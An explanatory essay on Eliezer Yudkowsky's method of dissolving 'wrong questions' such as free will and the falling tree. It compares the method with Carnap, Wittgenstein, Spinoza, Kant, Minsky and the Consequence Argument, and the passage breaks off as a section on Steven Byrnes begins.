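# Wrong questions: Yudkowsky's method of dissolving confused questions

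## What a wrong question is and how Yudkowsky says to handle one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, calls a question wrong if nobody can answer it on its own terms because it reflects how the human mind works and nothing in the world. His main example is "Do we have free will?" He set out his method for handling such questions in three blog posts from 8 and 9 March 2008: *Dissolving the Question*, *Wrong Questions* and *Righting a Wrong Question*. They belong to the Sequences, several hundred posts he wrote between 2006 and 2009. The Sequences first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and later moved to the community site LessWrong.

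Yudkowsky advises people to stop arguing for an answer and instead explain how the mind produces the question. He thinks that if the explanation is detailed enough, the question no longer seems open, and he calls this dissolving the question. The obvious objection is that explaining why people believe in free will may not settle anything about free will itself, and most of the disagreement about the method is over this point.

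### Recognising a wrong question

In *Wrong Questions*, Yudkowsky says that one sign of a wrong question is that you cannot imagine any concrete state of the world that would answer it. He starts with the old riddle about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. He asks what state of affairs would make "sound" really mean vibrations in the air and not an experience in somebody's head. You might reply that it is the state of affairs in which "sound" means vibrations. Yudkowsky then asks you to describe that state without the word "means" or any synonym for it, and there turns out to be nothing left to describe. He thinks the question of free will fails in the same way, whether physics is deterministic or partly random. His hardest case is "Why does anything exist at all?"

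A question can be impossible to answer without being wrong. Nobody will ever find out what Queen Elizabeth I was thinking when she woke on her fortieth birthday, because the information is lost. But anyone can imagine possible answers, so the question isn't confused. Yudkowsky expects the questions that seem most impossible to be the solvable ones, because a confusion can clear up, while lost information can't be recovered.

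The cue rests on the mind projection fallacy, an idea Yudkowsky took from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. It means treating a feature of your own thinking as a feature of the world. Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, described two forms of it. People may mistake something they have imagined for a real property of nature, or mistake their own ignorance for an indeterminacy in nature. He complained that statisticians speak of "random" variables as if randomness were a property like mass. He pointed out that one could write a hundred different computer programs, each fully deterministic, whose output would look random to anyone who did not know the rule. In *Mind Projection Fallacy*, Yudkowsky extended the idea to the dispute over "sound" and to old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist treated attractiveness as a property of the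 woman and forgot that it depends on who is looking.

The cue's reliability is doubtful because the result depends on the imagination of the person applying it. One reader of the original post applied it to the question "Are there such things as wrong questions?" and could think of no state of the world that would answer it. Another reader supplied one, in which evolution produces creatures whose reasoning is good enough for raising offspring but sometimes forms questions with false assumptions built in. That seems a fair answer. It also shows that people can get different results for the same question, so the cue gives little more than grounds for suspicion.

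### The falling tree

Yudkowsky's fullest worked example comes from a post of the previous month, *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*. He accepts the usual diagnosis of the falling tree argument, that one person is talking about vibrations and the other about hearing. He wants to know why people argue about it at all, and why the question can still seem unresolved after somebody has pointed this out.

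To explain it, he invents a factory that sorts objects into "bleggs" and "rubes". In *Neural Categories* he gives them five features: colour, shape, texture, whether they glow in the dark, and the metal inside. A typical blegg is a blue, furry, glowing egg that contains vanadium, and a typical rube is a smooth red cube that contains palladium and does not glow. But about 2% of the blue eggs contain palladium, and these glow as often as the others. A sorter should treat such an egg as a rube when choosing its bin, but as a blegg when predicting whether it will glow.

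Two simple neural networks could predict the features you have not seen from those you have. Network 1 connects every feature directly to every other feature, so five features need 10 connections and a hundred need 4,950. Network 2 connects each feature only to a single central unit, which stands for "blegg or rube", so five features need five connections and a hundred need a hundred. The features you have observed push the central unit one way or the other, and that determines the predictions for the rest. Network 2 is faster and takes less computation, and Yudkowsky thinks it is closer to how a brain works.

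Suppose you have examined an object completely and found that it is blue, egg-shaped and furry, that it glows, and that it contains palladium. Every unit in Network 1 now has a fixed value. The central unit in Network 2 can still take either value, although no further observation depends on it. Yudkowsky proposes that a person whose brain works roughly like Network 2 will experience that unsettled unit as a leftover question, "But is it really a blegg?" Vibrations and hearing normally go together, so people have one category for both, but a tree that falls in an empty forest produces vibrations that nobody hears. He makes the same diagnosis of the argument over whether Pluto is a planet, which continued among people who agreed about its orbit, shape and mass.

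This is only a sketch of the neuroscience. Yudkowsky calls the loose unit a metaphor and grants that real brains are far more complicated, and he reports no experiment showing that people's quarrels over words arise this way. The example does show that a system can be built in which a question stays open after every fact is known.

Not everyone who uses the word "dissolving" asks for this much. On LessWrong's *Dissolving the Question*, a wiki page about the method, the editors present the tree riddle as dissolved once somebody separates the two senses of "sound". For Yudkowsky that is the point at which the work starts. (The same page goes on to require an account of the thought process for free will, so the editors seem to use the word in both ways.)

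### Why a refutation is not enough

In *Dissolving the Question* Yudkowsky lists the usual philosophical responses to a question like free will. Some philosophers argue for yes or no, and more careful ones define their terms first. Others argue that the concept contradicts itself, or that it is meaningless because it has no testable consequences, an argument the logical positivists made famous. Yudkowsky thinks the charge of meaninglessness is correct in the case of the tree, but objects that it leaves a fact of psychology unexplained. Something in people's heads leads them to think they have free will, and a proof that they are confused may leave them just as confused as before.

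Yudkowsky is equally critical of evolutionary explanations. One such explanation is that hunter-gatherers who believed in free will were more optimistic and so had more children. He calls this "completely bogus", but his main objection would apply even if it were true. The story explains why a brain might come to hold the belief, but not how the brain produces it. A similar story about the tree would be that people who admitted an argument was pointless lost status, so their descendants inherited an instinct to keep arguing. With the network, by contrast, you can point to the part that causes the confusion, and each part is simple enough to understand.

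So he asks for a "stack trace", the programmer's term for the record of steps that led a program to a result. As an exercise, he asked his readers to write one for the free will debate without taking a side. Merely asserting that the brain runs some algorithm would not count, and the LessWrong wiki page *How an algorithm feels* warns that such an answer "might as well be magic".

### Tracing a belief back to its causes

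*Righting a Wrong Question* starts the stack trace by replacing "Why do I have free will?" with "Why do I think I have free will?" Whether or not you have free will, you certainly believe you do. That belief is an event in your brain, so the new question has an answer if events in brains have causes.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with his socks. He believes he is wearing socks because he sees them on his feet. He sees them because his retina is sending signals to his visual cortex, and it sends those signals because light in a certain pattern is falling on it. The light has that pattern because it bounced off the socks, which it could do because he was wearing them. He is wearing them because he put them on, and he put them on because he thought his feet would get cold. In this case, explaining why he believes he is wearing socks also answers the original question, "Why am I wearing socks?"

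Someone who sees a lake in the desert can trace the belief in the same way. Light from the sky bends in the hot air near the ground and reaches the eye from below, and the brain interprets it as water. Because no lake appears in this chain of causes, the belief is "not just explained, but explained away". Yudkowsky returned to the distinction a week later in *Explaining vs. Explaining Away*, where he disputed Keats's complaint that science had emptied the air of haunts and the mines of gnomes, and had unwoven the rainbow. Science explained away the haunts and gnomes, but it only explained the rainbow, which still exists.

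Yudkowsky accepts the explanation "I believe I am wearing socks because I am wearing socks" because every link in the chain from the socks to the belief can be explained in terms that are not themselves confusing. Optics explains the light, and biology explains the retina. Someone who says "I believe in free will because I have it" would likewise have to explain what in the brain detects free will and how that detector interacts with what it detects.

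A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had broken his own rule, because the sock chain skips over how a brain recognises socks in an image, whatever their angle or colour and with or without holes. Nobody could fully explain that step in 2008. The objection is right about the gap, but I doubt it damages the method, because an unexplained step is not necessarily a confusing one. Researchers in 2008 knew what an explanation of object recognition would look like, whereas it is hard to say even what a free-will detector would detect. The rule does rely on judging which steps are confusing, though, and people who disagree about free will or consciousness are likely to disagree about that too.

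### "Why does reality exist?"

One of Yudkowsky's examples in *Righting a Wrong Question* is changing "Why does reality exist?" to "Why do I think reality exists?" A commenter who tried this said they thought something existed because they thought they were experiencing something. The commenter then admitted, with some exasperation, that they thought so because they actually were experiencing something.

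This looks like the socks example, not the mirage. Whatever causes my belief that reality exists is part of reality, so the belief is both explained and true. The original question still stands because its assumption is correct. But we can't trace this fact to a cause, as we could with the socks, because anything that caused reality to exist would already have to exist.

A defender of the method could answer that the commenter traced the wrong belief, and should have traced the sense that existence calls for an explanation. Perhaps people learn to ask "why?" about things inside the world, where something could always have gone differently, and then ask it about the world as a whole. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has made a similar remark on his blog. If explaining a thing means saying what you would have had to change to prevent it, then the question becomes what anyone could have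 changed to make nothing exist. This is a promising start, but it is far from a full trace of the thinking that produces the question.

Derek Parfit's *Why anything?*, an essay in the London Review of Books, also argues that the question makes sense, even if it could have no answer. Parfit agreed that nothing could causally explain why the universe exists, and added that invoking God would not help, since God's existence would have no causal explanation either. But he thought it a mistake to conclude that the question is senseless. If he is right, failing to imagine an answer is not a sign of confusion in this case, even though this is the example where Yudkowsky relies on that cue most heavily.

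Yudkowsky says in *Wrong Questions* that he does not know the answer. He predicts that some insight into how his own mind works will make the question go away, and that no grand First Cause will turn up. His evidence is that other unanswerable questions have dissolved for him in this way, though he ranks those as easier.

### Beliefs about things that cause nothing

Numbers raise a different problem. The sock example depends on a principle Yudkowsky mentions in passing, that you cannot gain information about something without interacting with it, but nobody interacts with the number five. If you trace the causes of the belief that 2 + 3 = 5, you will find teachers, fingers, calculators and neurons, but no number. By the standard applied to the mirage, the belief should be explained away.

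Some philosophers accept roughly that conclusion. *Reasons to doubt the existence of numbers* (2002), a handout from a New York University course, asks students to imagine a tribe that teaches all its members from infancy an elaborate theory about infinitely many angels that never interact with anything. Their upbringing would fully explain the belief, and no outsider would treat the belief as evidence for angels. In *Does 2 + 3 = 5?* (2018), Mary Leng defends agreeing that 2 + 3 = 5 follows from the axioms of arithmetic while refusing to say outright that it is true, a position she calls a near absurdity.

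Yudkowsky would disagree. In *Math is Subjunctively Objective*, also from 2008, an imaginary opponent argues that Yudkowsky believes 2 + 3 = 5 only because his brain pictures two dots and three dots and arrives at five, and that he would say six if a burst of neutrinos disturbed his neurons. Yudkowsky accepts this account of his belief but answers that it does not explain the belief away, because an undisturbed brain is good evidence about sums. Its answers match the results from sheep, rocks and calculators. He replies "Damned if I know" when the opponent asks where the fact is, if it is outside his brain.

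He came back with a proper answer in 2012, in *Logical Pinpointing*. We pick out physical things by following causes, he proposed, but we pick out numbers with axioms. Start with 0 and say that every number has a successor. This allows the sequence to loop back on itself, so add that 0 is not the successor of anything and that no two numbers share a successor. There could still be stray chains of extra "numbers" unconnected to 0. To exclude them you need one more axiom, which is about all properties P:

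∀P [ (P(0) ∧ ∀x (P(x) → P(Sx))) → ∀x P(x) ]

Here Sx is the successor of x. In words, if 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with that property also has it, then every number has it. "Can be reached from 0" is such a property, so every number can be reached from 0. Only one structure satisfies all the axioms, and 2 + 2 = 4 is true in it. The theorem applies to apples in a bowl but not to colliding clouds, because apples happen to behave as the axioms describe and colliding clouds do not.

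The economist Steven Landsburg objected in a reply, *Accounting for Numbers* (2012). The last axiom is about all properties, so it belongs to second-order logic rather than ordinary logic. Landsburg's argument, which a reader quoted in a LessWrong thread, was that you cannot work out what follows from such an axiom until you understand what it means, and that this requires you to understand sets already. He concluded that Yudkowsky's account of numbers relied on sets, which it did not explain. Yudkowsky himself left open why logic should be stable at all.

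To keep arithmetic, Yudkowsky had to add a second way for a belief to be about something, one that involves no causal contact. So whoever is right about sets, a thing's absence from a belief's causal history no longer shows by itself that the belief is mistaken. You first have to know whether the thing is of a kind that would leave a trace.

### Knowing when you have finished

Yudkowsky's sign of success is that the question stops bothering you. According to *Dissolving the Question*, you have not finished if you still feel any dissatisfaction or suspect that somebody has talked you into something. But not having these feelings doesn't prove that you have finished. Yudkowsky warns that people who have really finished will know it, but people who think they have finished may be wrong, just as dreamers do not know they are dreaming.

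An editor of the LessWrong wiki ran into this problem while trying to define the term, and noted on the page's discussion thread that curiosity can also disappear because somebody has given a reason why the question is unimportant, or "a fake but convincing answer". The stack trace is meant to guard against this, since a fake answer should fail when you try to spell out its steps. But a detailed story about the brain can be consistent and still be false. Introspection will not reveal the error, so checking a stack trace would take experiments. Yudkowsky concedes in *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* that nobody can see their own neural networks by looking inward.

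The feeling may also be unreliable in the other direction. A traveller who understands how a mirage works still sees what looks like water on the road, even though they no longer believe it is there. If some philosophical intuitions behave like this, a question could keep nagging at someone who had already correctly explained where the intuition comes from, and by Yudkowsky's test, they would keep looking.

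## Earlier ways of making philosophical problems disappear

Philosophers were trying to get rid of problems without answering them long before 2008. In the twentieth century, many argued that a troublesome question was meaningless or came from a misuse of words. An older approach, dating back at least to Spinoza in the seventeenth century, explains how people come to believe in things such as free will. Yudkowsky's cue for recognising a wrong question is close to the twentieth-century approach, but his advice on what to do next belongs with the older one.

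### Carnap's test of meaning

Rudolf Carnap, a German philosopher and logical positivist, proposed a test in 1928 that closely resembles Yudkowsky's cue. He wrote in *The Meaning Criterion* that a statement has meaning only if it expresses a conceivable state of affairs. A state of affairs is conceivable, in his sense, if some imaginable experience would support it or count against it, even if nobody knows how to get that experience. His example is "there is a certain red color whose sight causes terror". Nobody knows where to find such a colour, but anyone can describe what seeing it would be like, so the statement is meaningful. Yudkowsky treats the question about Queen Elizabeth's waking thoughts in much the same way.

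Carnap then imagined two geographers who travel to Africa to find out whether a legendary mountain exists. One is a realist, who thinks physical things exist outside the mind, and the other is an idealist, who thinks only perceptions are real. They will agree on whether the mountain is there and on its position, shape and height. They disagree only when the realist adds that the mountain is also "real" and the idealist denies it. Neither can suggest an experiment that would settle this, so Carnap concluded that both claims are meaningless.

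Four years later, Carnap (1932), in *The Elimination of Metaphysics Through Logical Analysis of Language*, extended this verdict to the whole of metaphysics. He held that a sentence can be meaningless because it combines meaningful words wrongly, as in "Caesar is a prime number", or because it contains a word with no meaning. Suppose somebody invents the word "teavy" and insists that some things are teavy and others are not, but that no observation could show which. Carnap would not let them use the word. He kept revising his account of pseudo-problems, and Cordes, in *Rudolf Carnaps verschiedene Scheinproblemkonzeptionen*, distinguishes four phases in it up to 1935.

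Carnap's main target was Martin Heidegger, who had asked "What about this Nothing?" and answered that "The Nothing itself nothings". Carnap showed how ordinary grammar leads to such sentences. If you ask what is outside and somebody says "rain", you can then ask what the rain is doing. If they say "nothing", grammar also lets you ask what the nothing is doing, as if "nothing" were a name. In logical notation, the answer "nothing" becomes ¬∃x Outside(x), or "there is no x such that x is outside". This contains no name, so you can't ask what the nothing is doing.

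This is fairly close to a stack trace, because Carnap gives the steps that lead from a sensible sentence to a senseless one. But the steps are grammatical, and they do not explain why people who use "nothing" correctly every day would follow them to a senseless sentence.

Carnap did ask why so many eminent people had devoted themselves to metaphysics if it was meaningless. He answered that they were expressing an attitude to life, which art does better, and called metaphysicians "musicians without musical ability". This suggests a motive but doesn't explain how anyone arrives at a particular question. In 1928 he had also guessed that people believe in the reality of the external world partly because a mountain seems to resist their will. Yudkowsky would want to pursue this guess, but Carnap only mentioned it.

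A. J. Ayer, who popularised logical positivism in Britain, wanted to get rid of metaphysics but did not rely on such explanations. He argued that a metaphysician could reach a true conclusion by a bad route, so criticising how a metaphysical system came about was not enough to overthrow it. He criticised its statements instead. The same argument is the main objection to Yudkowsky's method.

Carnap's test is also stricter than Yudkowsky's. By 1932 he held that a statement asserts only as much as somebody could verify. Yudkowsky thinks it is meaningful and true to say that a photon still exists after it passes beyond the horizon of the expanding universe, although no observation could distinguish this from its vanishing.

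### Wittgenstein and the use of words

In his later work, Ludwig Wittgenstein tried to clear up misunderstandings about the use of words rather than set a test of meaning. These misunderstandings often arise because one kind of expression looks like another. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953, two years after his death, he described this inquiry as "grammatical".

One of Wittgenstein's examples is Augustine, who said that he knew what time was until somebody asked him. Augustine was also puzzled about how anyone can measure time, since the past has gone, the future has not arrived and the present has no length. Wittgenstein discussed this puzzle in *The Blue Book*, a set of notes he dictated to students in 1933 and 1934. He suggested that Augustine was thinking of measuring a length, such as the distance between two marks on a moving band when you can see only a small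 part of it at once. We use the word "measure" differently for time. If you remember what people do when they time a race, the difficulty goes away.

Wittgenstein's aims sound much like Yudkowsky's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein*, he wanted philosophical problems to "completely disappear", and he thought the real discovery was the one that let him stop doing philosophy when he wanted to. He also came close to describing the mind projection fallacy when he wrote, "We predicate of the thing what lies in the method of representing it."

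Wittgenstein and Yudkowsky disagree about the role of science in philosophy. Wittgenstein said that philosophers must not put forward theories or hypotheses, and should replace explanation with description. He thought they could solve philosophical problems by arranging what people already know. Yudkowsky uses neural networks as a hypothesis about the brain, which is the kind of claim Wittgenstein wanted to keep out of philosophy.

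Reminders about the use of words may well be enough for Augustine's puzzle. The falling tree is harder, because people can understand both uses of "sound" and still feel that something is unsettled. Wittgenstein expected this resistance, and wrote in the *Philosophical Investigations* that such problems have roots as deep in us as the forms of our language. But this only describes how strong the feeling is, and explaining what produces it would require a theory of the kind he ruled out.

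### Questions with false presuppositions

In an answer on the site AskPhilosophers, Maitzen (2013) described dissolving a problem more simply, as challenging the often unnoticed presuppositions that give rise to it. One of his examples is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose between boxes that somebody has already filled according to a very reliable prediction of your choice. Some philosophers think the problem falsely presupposes that we can understand the set-up.

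Roy Sorensen, in *Pseudo-Problems* (1993), agrees that challenging what everyone in a dispute takes for granted is a useful technique, like working backwards from a goal. But he thinks it is a mistake to define a pseudo-problem as a question with a false presupposition. That definition would wrongly include a question nineteenth-century astronomers asked, which was where to find Vulcan, an unseen planet that would have explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The question falsely presupposed that Vulcan existed, but the oddity was real and nobody was confused about what finding the planet would involve. Yudkowsky's definition handles this case better, since the question arose from something in the world.

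### Spinoza and Kant on why people believe

Spinoza argued in the *Ethics* (1677) that people think they are free because they are aware of their actions but not of the causes that determine them. In a letter he imagined a stone that becomes conscious while flying through the air. It would be aware of trying to keep moving but not of the hand that threw it, so it would believe it kept moving because it wanted to.

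David Chalmers, in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, lists Spinoza among earlier philosophers who tried to explain away people's intuitions about the mind. He also lists David Armstrong, who used the "headless woman illusion" in 1968. In this illusion, a performer covers a woman's head with black cloth in front of a black background. The audience does not see a head, so she seems to have none. Armstrong thought people make the same mistake about their minds. They do not notice by introspection that their thoughts are physical, so they conclude that their thoughts are not physical.

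Spinoza's explanation of free will has the same form, because he thought people see no cause and conclude that there is none. He was asking Yudkowsky's question, "Why do I think I have free will?", long before Yudkowsky. But his answer is incomplete, because most people don't know what causes their hiccups either, and they don't think they hiccup freely. Something about decisions in particular must produce the sense of freedom, and we can't identify it just by pointing to people's ignorance of causes.

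Kant called this kind of error "transcendental illusion". In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argued that people mistake the way they have to think for the way things are. Chalmers's example is the intuition that the self is a simple substance. You can put "I" in front of every thought you have, which tempts people to infer that the word names a single lasting thing.

Kant also thought that the illusion would persist even after we recognized it. An astronomer knows that the moon is no larger when it rises, but it still looks larger to him. Like the mirage, this is a problem for Yudkowsky's test of success if wrong questions behave the same way.

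### Minsky's confused machine

The closest forerunner of Yudkowsky's method came from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), he set out to explain why people become confused about how the mind is related to the body. He said that he would not try to solve the problem itself, but that a clear explanation of the confusion was worth having.

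He started from the idea that a creature needs a model of the world to predict the result of an experiment without carrying it out. The creature is part of the world, so its model includes a model of itself. You consult this self-model when somebody asks how tall you are. But if they ask what kind of thing you are, you have to describe the self-model in general terms, which requires a model of the self-model.

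Minsky thought that people's models of the world have roughly two parts. People use one for physical matters, such as what will hold up a table, and the other for goals, meanings and social life. Their models of themselves are divided in the same way, so when they describe these models they report having a body and a mind. They cannot say clearly how the two are related, because the connections between the parts are too complicated to describe.

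Minsky's account of free will is similar. When people ask how their own minds work, they find some areas where they know the rules and others where they don't. They could attribute the others to chance, but they dislike being ruled by chance as much as by laws. He guessed that this dislike begins in childhood, when people learn to resist being forced to do things. So they add a third part to their model of the mind and call it the will. They can never say anything definite about it, because whenever they discover a regularity in their behaviour, they move it to the part that follows rules. This would explain why people feel certain that free will differs from chance but cannot say how.

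Minsky concluded that intelligent machines would probably be as confused and stubborn about these things as people are. He thought the strength of their convictions would be evidence only about their models of themselves.

The divided self-model plays the same role as the central unit in Yudkowsky's network, because in both cases the question comes from how the system stores what it knows. Minsky's version is less exact. He could not say how a creature would tell which of its models to use for a question, and he said he did not regard the paper as finished. Yudkowsky's complaint about evolutionary stories also applies to Minsky's guess about childhood, which explains why people would want free will but not how they come to believe in it.

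They differ about what a good explanation would achieve. Minsky is closer to Kant on this point. He expected people to keep using separate models of mind and matter even after scientists had a single theory of both, because physics is too remote from everyday life to be useful there.

### The 2011 argument about whether the method was new

Luke Muehlhauser, a LessWrong contributor, argued in *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy* (2011) that the site's philosophy belonged to a movement that began with W. V. Quine in the 1960s. Quine thought that philosophy was continuous with science. He wanted philosophers to stop looking for ultimate foundations for knowledge and to study how people actually get from sensory stimulation to a picture of the world. "Why not settle for psychology?" he asked. Yudkowsky had written that he knew of no central store of this kind of philosophy, and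 Muehlhauser replied that hundreds of philosophers were doing it.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that agreeing with Quine about such basic matters was not interesting. He thought an ordinary naturalist would call free will nonsense and move on, but Yudkowsky wanted to know which algorithm in the brain would produce the intuitions and the apparent impossibilities. He asked for one philosophical question that these philosophers had dissolved into a cognitive algorithm: "Just tell me the question and sketch the algorithm."

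Muehlhauser cited Eric Schwitzgebel's work on introspection, and later posted a list of about twenty useful contributions from philosophers. Most of them do not meet the challenge. Schwitzgebel argues that people are poor judges of their own experience, even of how much of their visual field they see clearly. This gives reason to distrust intuitions about the mind, but it does not show how any of them leads to a philosophical question. Joshua Greene's brain-scanning studies come closer because he connects conflicting moral judgements with different mental processes, though he describes those processes only broadly.

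Minsky's paper meets the challenge in outline. Minsky, 43 years before Yudkowsky's posts, named the question and described the kind of system that would ask it. This doesn't help Muehlhauser much, since Minsky was an AI researcher, not a follower of Quine. But it counts against Yudkowsky's claim, in the same exchange, that he had seen this kind of thinking only in Gary Drescher's work, apart from rumours about books by Daniel Dennett that he had not read.

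Dennett, a leading philosopher who had studied with Quine, is a more awkward case for Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser described Dennett's *Freedom Evolves* (2003) as an account of how evolution produced the algorithms behind the experience of free will. In the book, Dennett uses chess programs on a deterministic computer to explain what it means to say that a player could have made a different move. This explains "could have" mechanically, but it does not fully explain why people find determinism threatening. Yudkowsky called Dennett a known exception, but he was poorly placed to judge how much of an exception Dennett was.

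The best answer to the challenge is Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006). Drescher describes a machine that works out what would follow from each of its possible actions and then takes the action with the best result. He argues that the machine really chooses, even though its choice is determined, and that people are wrong to infer that a fixed future makes choosing pointless. Muehlhauser had included the book on his list and noted that it grew out of Drescher's studies with Dennett. Yudkowsky replied that he had already praised the book and that he considered Drescher an AI researcher who had come to philosophy from outside.

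So this kind of explanation was not new in 2008, though Muehlhauser came to accept that Yudkowsky had arrived at it independently. Yudkowsky was more unusual in making it a general requirement and refusing to call a question finished until somebody had met it. Muehlhauser reasonably replied that the philosophers Yudkowsky dismissed were citing psychological research, while Yudkowsky's own account of free will, as far as Muehlhauser could remember, had cited none.

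## Applying the method to free will and agency

In March 2008 Yudkowsky asked his readers to write a stack trace for the free will debate, and in June he published his own. It begins in *Thou Art Physics* with why determinism seems threatening. When people hear that the laws of physics fix the future, they picture "Me" and "Physics" as two separate causes competing to determine what happens. If Physics determines everything, nothing is left for Me to determine. Yudkowsky thinks people assume this picture without explicitly believing it, and that it makes certain arguments sound reasonable, such as the claim in press releases that your brain makes your decisions and you don't.

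Yudkowsky's correction is that you are part of physics. A decision consists of events among atoms, just as a hand consists of fingers, a thumb and a palm. Nobody wonders whether the hand or its parts pick up a cup, because anyone can see that the hand consists of those parts. We can't see this with a decision because so many levels of organisation lie between it and the atoms.

### What "could" means to a planner

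Yudkowsky examined the word "could" in *Possibility and Could-ness*, also from June 2008. He expected somebody to object to his work on AI by saying that machines never really choose, since each was always going to act as it did. So he asked his readers to explain "could" without using "can", "possible" or any other synonym. In his explanation, the word reflects a label that a planning algorithm uses while working out what to do.

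Suppose a delivery robot with a deterministic program comes to a fork in the road. The program has motor commands that would take the robot down either road, so it labels both roads reachable. It does not label the far side of a nearby river reachable, because none of its commands lead there. It then predicts that the left road will take nine minutes and the right road six. It scores quicker routes higher, so it outputs the commands for turning right.

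Anyone who knew the program and its data could have worked out beforehand that the robot was certain to do B. The robot could also have done A, because A was reachable and only the result of the comparison kept the robot from doing it. A second robot whose steering has jammed to the right would also turn right, but if the left road had been quicker, only the first robot would have taken it.

The two statements about the first robot are compatible because they depend on different facts. "It was certain to do B" depends on everything about the robot, including how it scores the roads. "It could have done A" depends only on what the motor commands would do, not on the scores. People who take determinism to mean that every action but one is impossible confuse the two statements. The robot's program has to work out what would happen if the robot did A, even though the robot is certain to do B.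 If the programmer deleted A from the list because the robot was never going to do it, the program would have nothing to compare B with.

On this account, the future feels open because we treat the label "reachable" as a feature of the future itself. Yudkowsky does not conclude that choice is an illusion, because the robot's comparison really happens and makes the robot turn right. Of his earlier examples, choice is like the rainbow, which science explained, while a physically open future is like the lake in the desert, which science explained away.

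### Why he thinks choice requires determinism

Yudkowsky holds that choice, control and moral responsibility require determinism, or at least patches of it, a position he calls "Requiredism". If nothing connected your decision to raise your arm with the arm's movement, the decision would have no effect. He adds that moving the mind from the brain to a soul would not help, because the soul would also need some order by which its thoughts led to its decisions.

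This supports a weaker conclusion than the name suggests. Control requires connections that are reliable but not necessarily certain. A robot whose steering failed at random once in a thousand commands would still control where it went. One reader of *Thou Art Physics* suggested that people may feel free because they are complicated, partly indeterministic machines, and complained that Yudkowsky had not addressed this. Yudkowsky's allowance for "patches" of determinism is compatible with this idea. But he could fairly ask what the indeterminism would add, since a robot that sometimes turned left by chance would have no more control.

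### Whether this is ordinary compatibilism

Many philosophers reached Yudkowsky's conclusion before him. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. Of the 1,758 who answered the question about free will, 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, according to PhilPapers' results page, *Free will*. Another 19% favoured libertarianism, the view that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false, and 11% thought there is no free will.

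Most philosophers agree with Yudkowsky that free will and determinism are compatible, but a large minority, who have presumably heard the usual arguments, do not. Only 2.5% said the question was too unclear to answer and 1% said there was no fact of the matter, which are the answers closest to calling the question wrong. These figures may understate support for his diagnosis, since someone who thinks the question is confused could still choose "compatibilism".

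Yudkowsky can reply that his contribution is the stack trace, meaning the account of how the mind produces the question, and that a poll about the verdict doesn't bear on it. That is reasonable, but his verdict then depends on the same arguments as everyone else's. One reader complained at the time that he had neither affirmed nor denied free will. Another answered that you first have to say what you mean by free will, after which the answer may be yes or no, or the question may stop making sense.

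### The Consequence Argument

The best-known argument against compatibilism is Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. *No Easy Compatibilism* (Cyr and Gilley, 2025) sets it out step by step. Let P describe the complete state of the world before there were any people, let L be the laws of nature, and let Q be any true statement about what somebody does. "Np" means that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it. "□p" means that p is logically necessary.

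The argument uses two rules. Under Rule Alpha, nobody has a choice about what is logically necessary (Np follows from □p). Under Rule Beta, if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about whether q is true if p is, then nobody has a choice about q.

1. □((P ∧ L) → Q), which is what determinism means.
2. □(P → (L → Q)), which is line 1 rearranged.
3. N(P → (L → Q)), from line 2 by Rule Alpha.
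4. NP, because nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(L → Q), from lines 3 and 4 by Rule Beta.
6. NL, because nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. NQ, from lines 5 and 6 by Rule Beta.

Compatibilists usually reject line 4 or line 6. Some say that you were free to act differently, even though the past would then have had to be different. Others say that the laws of nature would have had to be different. Neither group believes that anyone can change the past or break a law of nature. Cyr and Gilley still think both replies have a drawback, because what has already happened seems to limit what you can do now.

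Cyr and Gilley then criticise three recent attempts to avoid that consequence. The one closest to Yudkowsky's approach is by the philosopher Christian List, who points out that many different arrangements of atoms could amount to the same state of mind. Some would lead to one decision and some to another, so a complete psychological description of you leaves more than one future open, even if physics does not. Cyr and Gilley reply that your atoms are in only one of those arrangements. They compare this to a video game whose code is already in a state that leads to one particular move, and argue that two moves seem open only because of what the player doesn't know.

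Cyr and Gilley do not discuss Yudkowsky, but the same criticism applies to the robot. "It could have done A" is true only if you leave out how the robot scores the roads, because that scoring left it no alternative.

Yudkowsky's best reply may be to reject Rule Beta. If "nobody has a choice about it" means that it does not depend on anyone's weighing of options, then the argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false. The robot's comparison of its options does not affect the distant past or the laws of physics, which together guarantee that the robot will turn right. But turning right does depend on the comparison, because the comparison is how the past leads to the turn. Cyr and Gilley mention an earlier counterexample to Rule Beta that led van Inwagen to revise the argument.

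An incompatibilist will answer that having a choice means something stronger, namely being able to do otherwise with everything else exactly as it was. Unlike the quarrel over the word "sound", this one bears on who deserves blame and punishment, which is part of why people care about free will. If deserving punishment requires the stronger ability, the robot example does not show that anyone has it. Some philosophers accept the Consequence Argument but hold that responsibility never required the ability to do otherwise, which is an ethical claim and needs an ethical argument.

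The stack trace also does not address the argument's premises. Yudkowsky may be right that people find determinism threatening because they picture "Me" and "Physics" as rivals, but that picture is not in any of the argument's seven lines. As Ayer said of metaphysicians, people can reach a true conclusion through faulty reasoning.

### Where the options come from

Another objection, from a LessWrong commenter, is that Yudkowsky never explains how the mind comes up with the options it considers. A chess program can work out its legal moves from the rules, but people have no list of everything they might do next. A defender replied that this is a very hard problem for cognitive science but not a philosophical confusion. The commenter thought it was too early to be sure, because a problem can look merely difficult until somebody tries to solve it.

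The defender is probably right about the central puzzle, since the robot shows how a deterministic system can choose from a list wherever the list came from. The gap matters more in particular cases. A man might die in a fire because he panics and never thinks of the back door. He had the key and knew the way, so a planner that considered the door would have labelled it reachable. People disagree about whether he "could" have escaped, and Yudkowsky's account does not settle which of them is using the word correctly.

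### Byrnes on why a mechanism seems unable to choose

Many people can follow the robot example and still feel that no mechanism could really choose. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, offers a more detailed stack trace for that feeling in *The Active Self* (2024, revised 2026).

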